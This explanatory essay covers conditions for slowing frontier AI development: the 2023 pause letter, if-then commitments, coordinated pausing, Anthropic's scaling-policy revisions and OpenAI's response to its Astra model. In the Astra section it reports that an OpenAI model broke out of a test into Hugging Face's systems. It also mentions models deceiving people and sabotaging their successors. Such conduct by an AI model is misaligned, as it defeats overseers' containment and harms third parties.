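# Triggers for Slowing Frontier AI and Who Decides Them

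## What a slowdown trigger is made of

Frontier models are the AI models at or near the highest general capability at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in the spring of 2023 but no longer is. Only a few companies build such models, and since 2023 those companies, their critics and several governments have argued about when the work should slow down. A slowdown trigger is a condition, set in advance, that commits developers or governments to delay, restrict or stop work on frontier models once it is met.

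A company that has finished a model has strong incentives to find the risks acceptable, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). This is the main reason to set a limit early, because a limit that the company has already written down is harder to reason away.

### The six parts

A complete trigger has six parts. The *signal* is what someone observes, such as the computing power behind a model, its score on a test, or an accident. The *threshold* is the level at which the signal calls for a response. Someone has to *measure* the signal, and someone has to *decide* whether it has crossed the threshold, though they need not be the same person. The *response* is what happens after that decision, and the *release condition* is what must be true before the restriction ends.

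Choosing a signal means trading ease of measurement against how well the signal tracks risk. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, is easy to measure, and developers can forecast it before training starts. The European Union's AI Act uses it to class general-purpose models above 10^25 operations as a systemic risk. But Koessler and colleagues call compute a very imperfect proxy for risk and would use it only as a first filter. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites a 1.5-billion-fold increase in the compute behind top models over fourteen years, so a threshold that covers only frontier models today will soon cover ordinary products. Better data and algorithms also keep raising what developers can get from a fixed amount of compute, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*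 (Finke, 2026) makes this point about treaties that would cap compute.

Capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, are a more direct measure of danger. An estimate of the risk itself would be the most direct, and other industries use one. Under US aviation guidance, for example, failures that prevent safe flight and landing should be no more likely than one in a billion per flight-hour. AI has little accident data to support such a figure. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, and then to base their decisions mainly on capabilities.

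Responses differ in what they stop. A developer can halt a model's training, its use inside the company, or its release to customers, and any one of these can go ahead without the others. An unreleased model can still write code for its successor. In November 2026 Anthropic promised that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The promise restricts one internal use and does not limit training or release. The mathematician Olle Häggström quotes it in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) and finds it almost worthless.

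Another possible response is to slow development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for "pacing", in which companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators confirm that they have. Häggström compares this to easing off the accelerator when driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international deal. Under the mildest response, a company that crosses a threshold might only have to notify its board or a regulator, or run deeper tests.

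Release conditions have had the least attention of the six. Finke reviewed arms-control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, and found none with criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly cover a country that wants to leave early. Finke then graded several ways of ending a limit on AI. A fixed time limit is very easy to verify but gives almost no indication of whether the danger has passed. An absence of AI incidents is also easy to verify, but a quiet period under restrictions is weak evidence about what would happen without them, and someone who wanted the limit to last could stage an incident. Progress in preparedness, meaning safety research plus society's readiness for the effects of AI, tracks the danger best but is harder to verify, since experts would have to agree on what counts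 as enough.

### The open letter of March 2023

The best-known early call for a slowdown, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), left much unspecified. Published on 22 March, it eventually collected more than 31,000 signatures. It asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months.

| Part | Specified | Left open |
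|---|---|---|
| Signal | How powerful a system is | How to measure power |
| Threshold | GPT-4 | Any number |
| Who measures | Nobody by name; the pause should be "public and verifiable" | Who would verify it, and how |
| Who decides | The labs; governments if the labs do not act quickly | Which governments, and after how long |
| Response | A halt to training above the threshold | Checks or penalties for a lab that carried on |
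| Release condition | At least six months | What must be true at the end |

The response was the clearest part. Nine days later the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) confirmed that other AI research could continue and that existing products could stay on the market. In reply to the complaint that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, the institute said that training compute was a good proxy and that a pause could cover runs above "some threshold", but it did not propose one.

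The letter had a worse gap in its terms for ending the pause. The institute wanted labs and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors and strict enough to make systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. But the letter did not require those protocols to exist before training resumed, and the institute conceded that the wider governance work would take longer than six months. A lab could have complied fully by waiting until late September 2023 and then resuming with nothing changed. The institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence is better in this respect because it calls for a prohibition that lasts until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, as well as strong public support, though somebody would still have to certify both.

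Amodei later made a different criticism of the letter, that slowing down "made little sense back then" because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 do show such behaviour, and Amodei now thinks an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

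The objection is strong against pausing to allow time for laboratory research, but weaker against the letter's other purposes. Regulators, auditors and a system for tracking large stocks of computing power all take time to build, and that work could have started before any model was able to deceive people. Amodei also runs one of the companies that a pause would have applied to.

### If-then commitments and tripwires

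Company policies adopted a more conditional form, the if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it for a general audience in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), using chemical and biological weapons as the example.

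The "if" in that example is a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance, say above 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Karnofsky imagines someone with a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. The "then" is that even determined users must reliably fail to get such advice from the model, and terrorists must be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. A developer that cannot ensure both should not deploy the model or even store it.

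Under this commitment, work resumes when the safeguards exist, a release condition that the 2023 letter lacked. The commitment is also easier to agree on. Someone who expects the dangerous capability next year and someone who expects it never to arrive can both accept the commitment, because the sceptic expects to do little more than some testing.

The testing is hard, though, because nobody can run the experiment that would settle the question, which is to give novices the model and see whether they produce a weapon. Testers instead use laboratory tasks with harmless substitutes or, far more often, quizzes. A model that does badly on an easy quiz is probably far from the threshold, but a good score doesn't show how close a model is. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, with safeguards required once tests suggest the capability is near, before it is clearly present. Even then, no test can fully rule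 out a capability, since better prompting, new tools or further training may bring it out later. Karnofsky also grants that the approach suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up over many small incidents.

Karnofsky suggests that early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause that lets a developer stop complying if a rival outside the scheme is close to building a more capable model. This would be a second release condition, unrelated to whether the model is safe.

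Some company promises specify much less than this. The 2024 version of Anthropic's scaling policy committed the company to pause as needed until the matching safeguards were ready. By contrast, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 25% for its policy on halting development. The company had promised to "pause development when necessary", but did not explain what would make a pause necessary or how one would proceed. Of the six parts, this promise includes a response but no signal or threshold.

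Which capabilities deserve a commitment at all? Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls the capability in the "if" clause a tripwire and offers five criteria for a good one:

- It connects to a plausible threat, a risk to society beyond those that already exist.
- Cutting the risk may take difficult safeguards. If cheap ones would do, developers can simply adopt them now.
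- The potential damage is very high: a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion.
- The description is precise enough to guide a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice.
- The capability might emerge relatively soon.

Most of the capabilities that are excluded fail the damage criterion. The ability to help with large-scale fraud probably fails it, because early losses would push banks to improve their defences before the total grew too large. The limit eval is the more original idea. A model that passes one might still be harmless outside the laboratory, but the developer would have no practical way left to find out, so Karnofsky thinks it should assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability.

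This exercise produces six candidate tripwires. Two are helping novices and helping state programmes with chemical and biological weapons. Two involve cyberattacks: raising a mid-sized state's abilities to the level of the top intelligence services, and finding new software vulnerabilities much faster. The other two are far cheaper political persuasion and the automation of AI research. Karnofsky presents the list as a sketch, based on rough damage estimates and conversations with company teams, government institutes and specialists, and says the case for the two cyber tripwires is probably weaker than for some of the rest. Karnofsky discloses a marriage to Anthropic's president and a resulting financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

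### Coordinated pausing

A commitment by one company does nothing to hold back its rivals, who may be weeks away from a model with the same dangerous capability. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), a GovAI paper, proposed a scheme in five steps to deal with this:

1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails, its developer pauses.
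3. Other developers hear of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume only when they reach a safety threshold.

Besides pausing training, developers would hold back deployment, restrict access to similar models that customers already use, and stop publishing related research, so that nobody outside the scheme could quickly copy the result. The paper contrasts this with a general moratorium, such as the one in the 2023 letter, which applies to everybody once, on a set date. Its scheme applies each time a test finds something and otherwise leaves developers alone.

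They also distinguish the threshold for stopping from the threshold for restarting, and suggest that the second might be higher. A model that failed one set of tests might have to pass a harder and more varied set before work on it resumes. That seems sensible, since a developer under pressure to restart could otherwise adjust the model until it barely passed the test it had failed.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of pausing, which differ mainly in who decides when to resume. Under voluntary pausing, each developer decides alone, restrained only by public pressure. Under a contract, the developers decide together. In a third version, a single auditor tests everyone's models and gives permission to resume, and in the most demanding version, a regulator does so by law. Alaga and Schuett think the shared auditor is close to the best compromise between what would be good and what companies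 might accept. They worry about self-testing because a developer can, deliberately or not, run its tests in a way that keeps the model under the threshold. With several competing auditors, a company that is behind might welcome a pause, or try to trigger one, to catch up. Competition law may also prevent rivals from agreeing to stop work together.

The scheme gives no numbers, and it leaves open both the danger threshold and which models count as "similar". The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that labs should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Such high agreement is easy to understand, because each respondent could interpret "sufficiently" differently.

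### Two illustrations with numbers

**Illustration 1: when a delay pays.** Let p be the chance of a disaster if work goes ahead at full speed, r the share of that risk which a delay would remove, L the loss if the disaster happens, and C the cost of the delay. On average the delay is worth having when

p × r × L > C.

If p = 2% and r = 25%, then p × r = 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005, so the delay is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.5% of L. Karnofsky's primer cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that Covid-19 would cost the world $13.8 trillion in output by 2024. For a disaster of that size, the delay would be worthwhile if it cost less than $69 billion.

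This is close to Karnofsky's test for tripwires: the expected damage that safeguards prevent should outweigh their downsides, including the benefits that a delay postpones. Those benefits are medical as well as commercial. Amodei, who argues for slowing down, also mentions a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Much of the disagreement over slowdowns is about r, though people argue loudly about p. Amodei's complaint about the 2023 letter amounts to saying that r was then close to zero, in which case no p or L short of certain catastrophe could justify a pause with significant drawbacks. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, which suggests that r is low for a delay of a few weeks. The value of r can even be negative, if careful developers wait while a careless one takes the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part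 2* (2026), Amodei argues that p is not fixed, because it depends on how developers train and test their models and on whether they hold them back when something looks wrong.

**Illustration 2.** A test that is right 90% of the time can still produce as many false alarms as true ones. Suppose that 10% of new models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, it flags 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 90 of the 900 safe ones, so half of its 180 alarms are false.

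The rarer dangerous models are, the larger the share of alarms that are false. If only 1% of models are dangerous, the same test gives 9 true alarms and 99 false ones. A second, equally accurate test would help, provided its errors are unrelated to the first test's. In the original example, pausing only when both tests raise an alarm would stop 81 dangerous models and 9 safe ones, so nine in ten pauses would be justified. But 19 dangerous models would get through instead of 10. Alaga and Schuett face the same tension when they ask for a threshold high enough to make pauses rare but low enough to miss almost nothing. A better test can reduce both kinds of error, while changing the threshold on the same test reduces one kind and increases the other.

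### Why the same facts give different thresholds

Two people can accept every number in these illustrations and still disagree about when to stop. If half of all alarms are false, pausing at each alarm makes sense for anyone who thinks that stopping a dangerous model does more good than stopping a safe one does harm. With 11 false alarms for every true one, the good has to be more than 11 times the harm. Someone who has a pandemic in mind will easily believe that it is, but someone who thinks mainly of delayed medicines, and expects most dangerous models to do limited damage, may not.

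Koessler and colleagues identify three such judgements that no measurement can settle: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty about all of these. The third may divide people most. Suppose the 2% in the first illustration is the middle of a range from 0.1% to 10%. The most that a delay should cost then varies a hundredfold, from 0.025% to 2.5% of the loss. A cautious person will plan for the top of that range and a bolder one for the middle, without either making an error.

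Older industries also rely on judgement. British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million, which leaves another hundredfold range to judgement. But a public body chose these figures. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to choose them for AI too. For now, companies choose implicitly whenever they decide to train or release a model.

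## Anthropic's scaling policy: from an automatic pause to a conditional one

Anthropic turned the if-then idea into company policy in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy. It was the first developer to do so, and Williams and Freund count eleven others since, in their GovAI analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The 2023 policy required the company to stop training stronger models whenever its safeguards fell behind. Since rewriting the policy in February 2026, Anthropic has promised to delay only if its rivals are well behind it or are already taking strong precautions.

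### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each stricter than the one below. Each level had a deployment standard, which limited what users could get a model to do, and a security standard, which set how well the company had to protect the model's weights from theft. In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) recalls that it defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above mostly blank because it could not yet tell what safeguards such models would need.

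The rules applied in four steps:

1. At least every three months, Anthropic tested its models for a short list of dangerous capabilities.
2. The tests had a safety margin. They were supposed to raise the alarm while a model was still a sixfold increase in scale short of the threshold.
3. Once a model reached the threshold, the next level's deployment and security standards applied to it.
4. If Anthropic could not meet those standards, it had to pause until it could.

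Anthropic was fairly open about the fourth step in 2023. Its announcement, quoted in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, acknowledged that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran the safeguards. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company still called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. The pause was automatic in that nobody had to argue for it once a model reached the threshold, though somebody at Anthropic still had to judge whether it had.

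A footnote also let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in some circumstances, and Williams and Freund trace how this exception grew. In 2023 it covered an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor heading for imminent global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could invoke it if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then put significant effort into urging the US government to regulate.

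The October 2024 revision, version 2.0, also loosened the testing rules. Anthropic doubled the interval between full assessments to six months and dropped the sixfold margin, saying nobody could calculate such a margin with confidence. It stopped using tests that its board had approved in advance and instead required staff to make a positive case that each model was far enough from the thresholds. A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own now led only to more testing, not automatically to stricter safeguards.

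Anthropic also reviewed its first year under the policy and reported some lapses, which remain on its page of past versions (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, which hardly matters. More seriously, it had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Testers who underestimate a model can miss that it has crossed a threshold, though Anthropic thought the risk of a large error was low.

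### Biological weapons and the level-3 safeguards

Anthropic first activated its level-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The threshold for these safeguards was a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons.

Anthropic had not established that any of its models could do this. It said its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic also supported a long trial in a working laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish.

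The company calls this the "zone of ambiguity", and it treated doubt as a reason to act. Under the 2024 rule, people who wanted to keep the weaker safeguards had to show that a model was safely below the threshold. Once they could no longer do so, the stricter standard applied. A rule like this works best when a false alarm does little harm, and here the harm was fairly small. Anthropic describes the costs as reasonable, and it released the model.

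The deployment safeguards had four layers in the plan that Anthropic published in October 2024:

- access controls, which let vetted users such as safety testers work under different restrictions;
- classifiers, meaning smaller AI models that read prompts and answers in real time and block dangerous ones;
- slower monitoring, in which a cheap model scans conversations and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model;
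- a rapid response to newly found jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the safeguards.

Anthropic never had to pause, because it had been building the classifiers for at least seven months before it needed them. Under an if-then commitment, the prospect of a pause is supposed to push a company to prepare in time, and Anthropic credits its policy with this effect. Nobody can say whether it would have paused if the classifiers had been late.

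The precaution persuaded few people outside the company. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it hard evidence of danger to show governments and competitors. Saying only that it could not rule out the danger made a much weaker case.

### Why poor security could halt training

Classifiers protect a model only while it runs on its developer's systems, so a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the classifiers. An unreleased model is therefore dangerous too, as soon as capable weights exist, which may be well before training ends. For this reason, Anthropic's old commitment covered training as well as deployment, and the company set conditions for storing a model as well as for offering it to customers.

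A company with weak classifiers can keep its model private until the classifiers improve, but this doesn't fix weak security. The company must either protect the weights better or not have them, so a gap in security can require a halt to training even when nobody plans a release.

The planned level-3 controls included approval by several people before anyone could reach the weights, a ban on unapproved software on staff computers, and fake weights placed as bait for intruders. The standard already didn't require Anthropic to stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. On 14 May 2025, in the same month that it activated level 3, Anthropic extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the biological threat comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, that a jailbreak is more likely than a theft to give them one, and that few employees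 could steal the weights anyway. The argument is plausible, although one thief who posted the weights online would give everybody an unguarded copy. The timing looks bad in any case, because Anthropic relaxed the standard just as it had to meet it.

The higher levels posed a much bigger problem, and security was the part of the policy most likely to force a real pause. RAND, an American research organisation, grades the security of model weights on its own scale. Its level 4 would protect against theft by state-level attackers, and its level 5 aims to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable ones. Anthropic cites RAND's judgment that level 5 is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Under the 2023 rules, a model that needed level 5 protection would have meant an indefinite halt.

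### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends to the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its level-3 protections or improve on them | A strong argument that neither use of the product nor theft makes catastrophe significantly more likely |
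| Helping expert teams to make novel ones | Extend level-3 protections to more uses; advise governments on detection and response | The same argument, covering well-funded attackers; probably RAND level 4 |
| AI with the access and skill for high-stakes sabotage, such as tampering with its successors | Report on capabilities, behaviour and monitoring | A strong argument that the AI will not do it |
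| Automated research and development | Ambitious security research, full logs of critical development work, systematic alignment tests | A strong argument covering outsiders, staff up to the chief executive, and the AI itself; probably RAND level 4 |

The middle column mostly lists work to be done, while the right-hand column describes how safe the result should be. Anthropic could do everything in the middle column and still run models that fall short of its own idea of safety. It acknowledges this and declines to commit to the recommendations unilaterally.

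Williams and Freund describe the change as a shift in baseline. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did not match them. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. They also stress that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place.

In place of the old commitment, Anthropic took on more duties to publish. It sets non-binding goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and publicly grades its own progress. One goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match all the outside participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays people who find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it finished on 6 October 2026, ahead of the January 2027 target. Non-binding goals can evidently still produce work, though Anthropic itself judged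 whether it had met this one.

Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers its public models and some that it uses only internally, and must explain why the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each report and make the final decision on development and deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the directors, must also approve the report when the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the idea that a model adds little to the danger rivals' models already pose.

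Outside review is mandatory only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has redacted so much that a reader of the public version cannot judge its conclusions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to anyone there. They see a nearly complete report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The chief executive and the scaling officer will normally have approved the report by then, and reviewers have no power to stop the company, though their comments can embarrass it.

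### When Anthropic would now delay

The remaining promises to delay are in an appendix on competitors. They depend on the term "highly capable", which describes a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold. The first three rows below come from the appendix, and the last is inferred from what the appendix omits.

| Situation, as Anthropic judges it | Must it delay? | What ends the delay |
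|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Yes | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or the loss of its significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor at or near this level can make such an argument | Yes | Matching the competitors' overall reduction of risk, or doing better |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Not necessarily; it must make a significant effort to match the safeguard | Does not apply |
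| A competitor is close behind and careless, or the evidence about competitors is unclear | No | Does not apply |

The duty no longer applies if one rival at Anthropic's level cannot show that its models are safe, even if every other rival can. The duty that comes with a clear lead also ends once a rival catches up, whether or not Anthropic has made its model any safer. Both duties apply only to highly capable models, so a model's ability to help expert teams build a novel biological weapon would not, by itself, require the company to delay anything.

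Anthropic makes all of these judgements itself. It warns that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its best judgement. The appendix names no official to make these judgements, but the scaling officer interprets the policy and makes the final decision on development with the chief executive.

Anthropic can delay even when no rule requires it to, and it added a sentence saying so in version 3.1 of the policy, in April 2026. On 30 November it postponed the release of its latest frontier model by six weeks to work on security (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei may extend the delay in January if progress disappoints. He also writes that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Neither statement includes a threshold that an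 outsider could check.

### The research threshold, from version 3.0 to version 3.4

Much now depends on a single threshold, which Anthropic has had trouble defining. In version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, which is much harder because doubling research effort does not usually double progress.

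Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July and still the latest version in early December, offers two ways to cross. One is for its models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration", which has three parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the normal rate. The normal rate is whichever is faster of two figures: the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and the best it has actually sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models.
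- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

In Anthropic's example of what doubling means, compute grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so progress has doubled if one year brings an 81-fold gain, rather than an 18-fold one.

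Under Version 3.4, Anthropic would also not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools made research dramatically faster but other factors slowed it down by as much, leaving the overall rate constant. Many people would judge this case differently. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect the start of runaway recursive self-improvement, which steady progress doesn't indicate. But in this case the company might already depend heavily on AI to do its research, which is a risk in itself and one the threshold would not detect.

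The other revisions mostly concern oversight. Version 3.2 (April) gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 (May) redefined the threshold for novel weapons as a model that can stand in for one of the few hundred specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction in a Risk Report. It also narrows guaranteed access to the unredacted version from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

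On 10 November 2026, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors in a regulatory filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this with a document from the day before, in which Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it. Both statements can be true, because the filing relied on what the company expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress.

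Anthropic had estimated in its August Risk Report that AI development was speeding up by a factor of less than 2. Zinner reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. Nobody can measure the pace of AI research finely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that it had not.

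Outsiders cannot check much of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to redact METR's findings and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other developers. That may well be right, but it also means the public is least likely to see the best evidence of acceleration.

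Crossing the threshold activates Anthropic's security and monitoring plans and can make outside review mandatory, but it does not by itself stop any work. Anthropic must delay only if it also concludes that its competitors are well behind or that all of them are careful. The 14-day wait it announced later in November is a separate promise.

### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic defends the rewrite mainly by arguing that a lone pause could make the world less safe. If one developer stops to build safeguards and the others carry on, the least careful of them sets the pace of development. The developer that paused falls behind and loses the chance to do safety research on the strongest models and to influence everyone else.

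The argument depends on how much more risk a rival would add if a careful developer paused. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the careful developer adds 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe and a careless rival adds 3, for a total of 4. If the careful developer pauses and the rival continues as before, the total falls to 3. But if customers, money and talented staff move to the rival, which then expands until it adds 4.5 points, the pause raises the total. In this example, the pause lowers the total only if the rival's contribution grows by less than a third.

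Anthropic offers no estimate of that growth and acknowledges that the situation "has not yet arisen". A pause might also slow the rival down. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the whole field, which suggests that a leader who stopped would ease some of the pressure on others to race. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and could have prompted governments to solve the coordination problem. They do not expect the same reaction to a Risk Report that finds the danger unacceptable and then justifies going ahead. They still consider the coordination problem real, and it is hard to disagree, since a six-month halt by one company out of several could easily achieve very little.

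The complaint that the thresholds were ambiguous is a less convincing reason for the rewrite. When thresholds were ambiguous in 2025, Anthropic erred on the side of caution, and this worked. The new thresholds are also no clearer, as two revisions of the research threshold in five months show.

A better argument concerns incentives. If crossing a threshold could force a ruinous halt, a company has a strong incentive to decide that it has not crossed it. The company may be more honest if the penalty is lower. The November filing is consistent with this argument, since Anthropic announced that it had met its most serious threshold when doing so did not oblige it to stop.

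### Whether it was ever a commitment

Critics object that a promise is not worth much if the company that made it can rewrite it shortly before it becomes burdensome. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the abandoned commitments include one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. In a second post on the details, Mowshowitz adds that many people had relied on the old promises in important decisions. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* remembers Anthropic employees insisting that this was an explicit commitment and that outsiders should hold the company to it, in almost every conversation on the subject.

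Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Karnofsky is right about what the policy said, but grants that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself. Anthropic benefited from that impression, and Williams and Freund note that the company failed to correct it.

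The timing supports the critics. Since March 2025 the policy had included a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to set out the main risks from misaligned models and explain how it had reduced them to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later version 3.0 of the policy removed both the threshold and the obligation. Anthropic acknowledges that it restructured the policy before reaching the higher levels because it doubted that it could meet their requirements alone.

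Williams and Freund initially opposed the change but came to support it. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and actually pause, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third option, partly because the second would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk its models added. Their argument is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's honesty in 2026, but they already doubted that the company would ever have paused, which reflects poorly on the promise it made in 2023.

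They still worry that other developers will cite the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing more in return. They also think Anthropic could have bound itself more tightly without giving up much, for instance by setting a minimum level of spending on its safety goals or requiring the board to approve any model above a certain capability. At present, the chief executive and the scaling officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. A notice period would also help, since Anthropic is allowed to publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

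## OpenAI's Astra: a critical cyber rating during development

Anthropic never had to pause under its old policy, but OpenAI stopped some of its work in August 2026 after tests suggested that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the top level of the company's risk scale. OpenAI released the model four weeks later.

### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI first published its scaling policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. The framework tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. Models can reach two levels, High and Critical. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with the model, explains the biological levels. A model at the High level can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. One at the Critical level could help an expert develop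 a highly dangerous new threat, or do all of the engineering without a human.

In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can do either of these things:

- find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and turn them into working exploits, with no human involved;
- plan a new kind of attack on a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

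OpenAI uses "hardened" for "well-protected" and gives no number for "many". It had not rated any model Critical before Astra, and it rated Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, High in cybersecurity.

A model rated Critical needs stronger safeguards while OpenAI is still developing it, as well as before release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two ways such a model could cause severe harm. People could misuse it, mostly once they have access. The model could also take harmful actions that nobody authorised, and this can happen during training, as soon as it runs code and uses tools. Another OpenAI model had recently taken such actions when it broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

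### What stopped, and for how long

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The evaluations were preliminary and testing continued, but OpenAI began to apply stricter controls at once. Anthropic had also responded to uncertainty with stricter controls when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but OpenAI did so in the middle of development, when a false alarm delays research.

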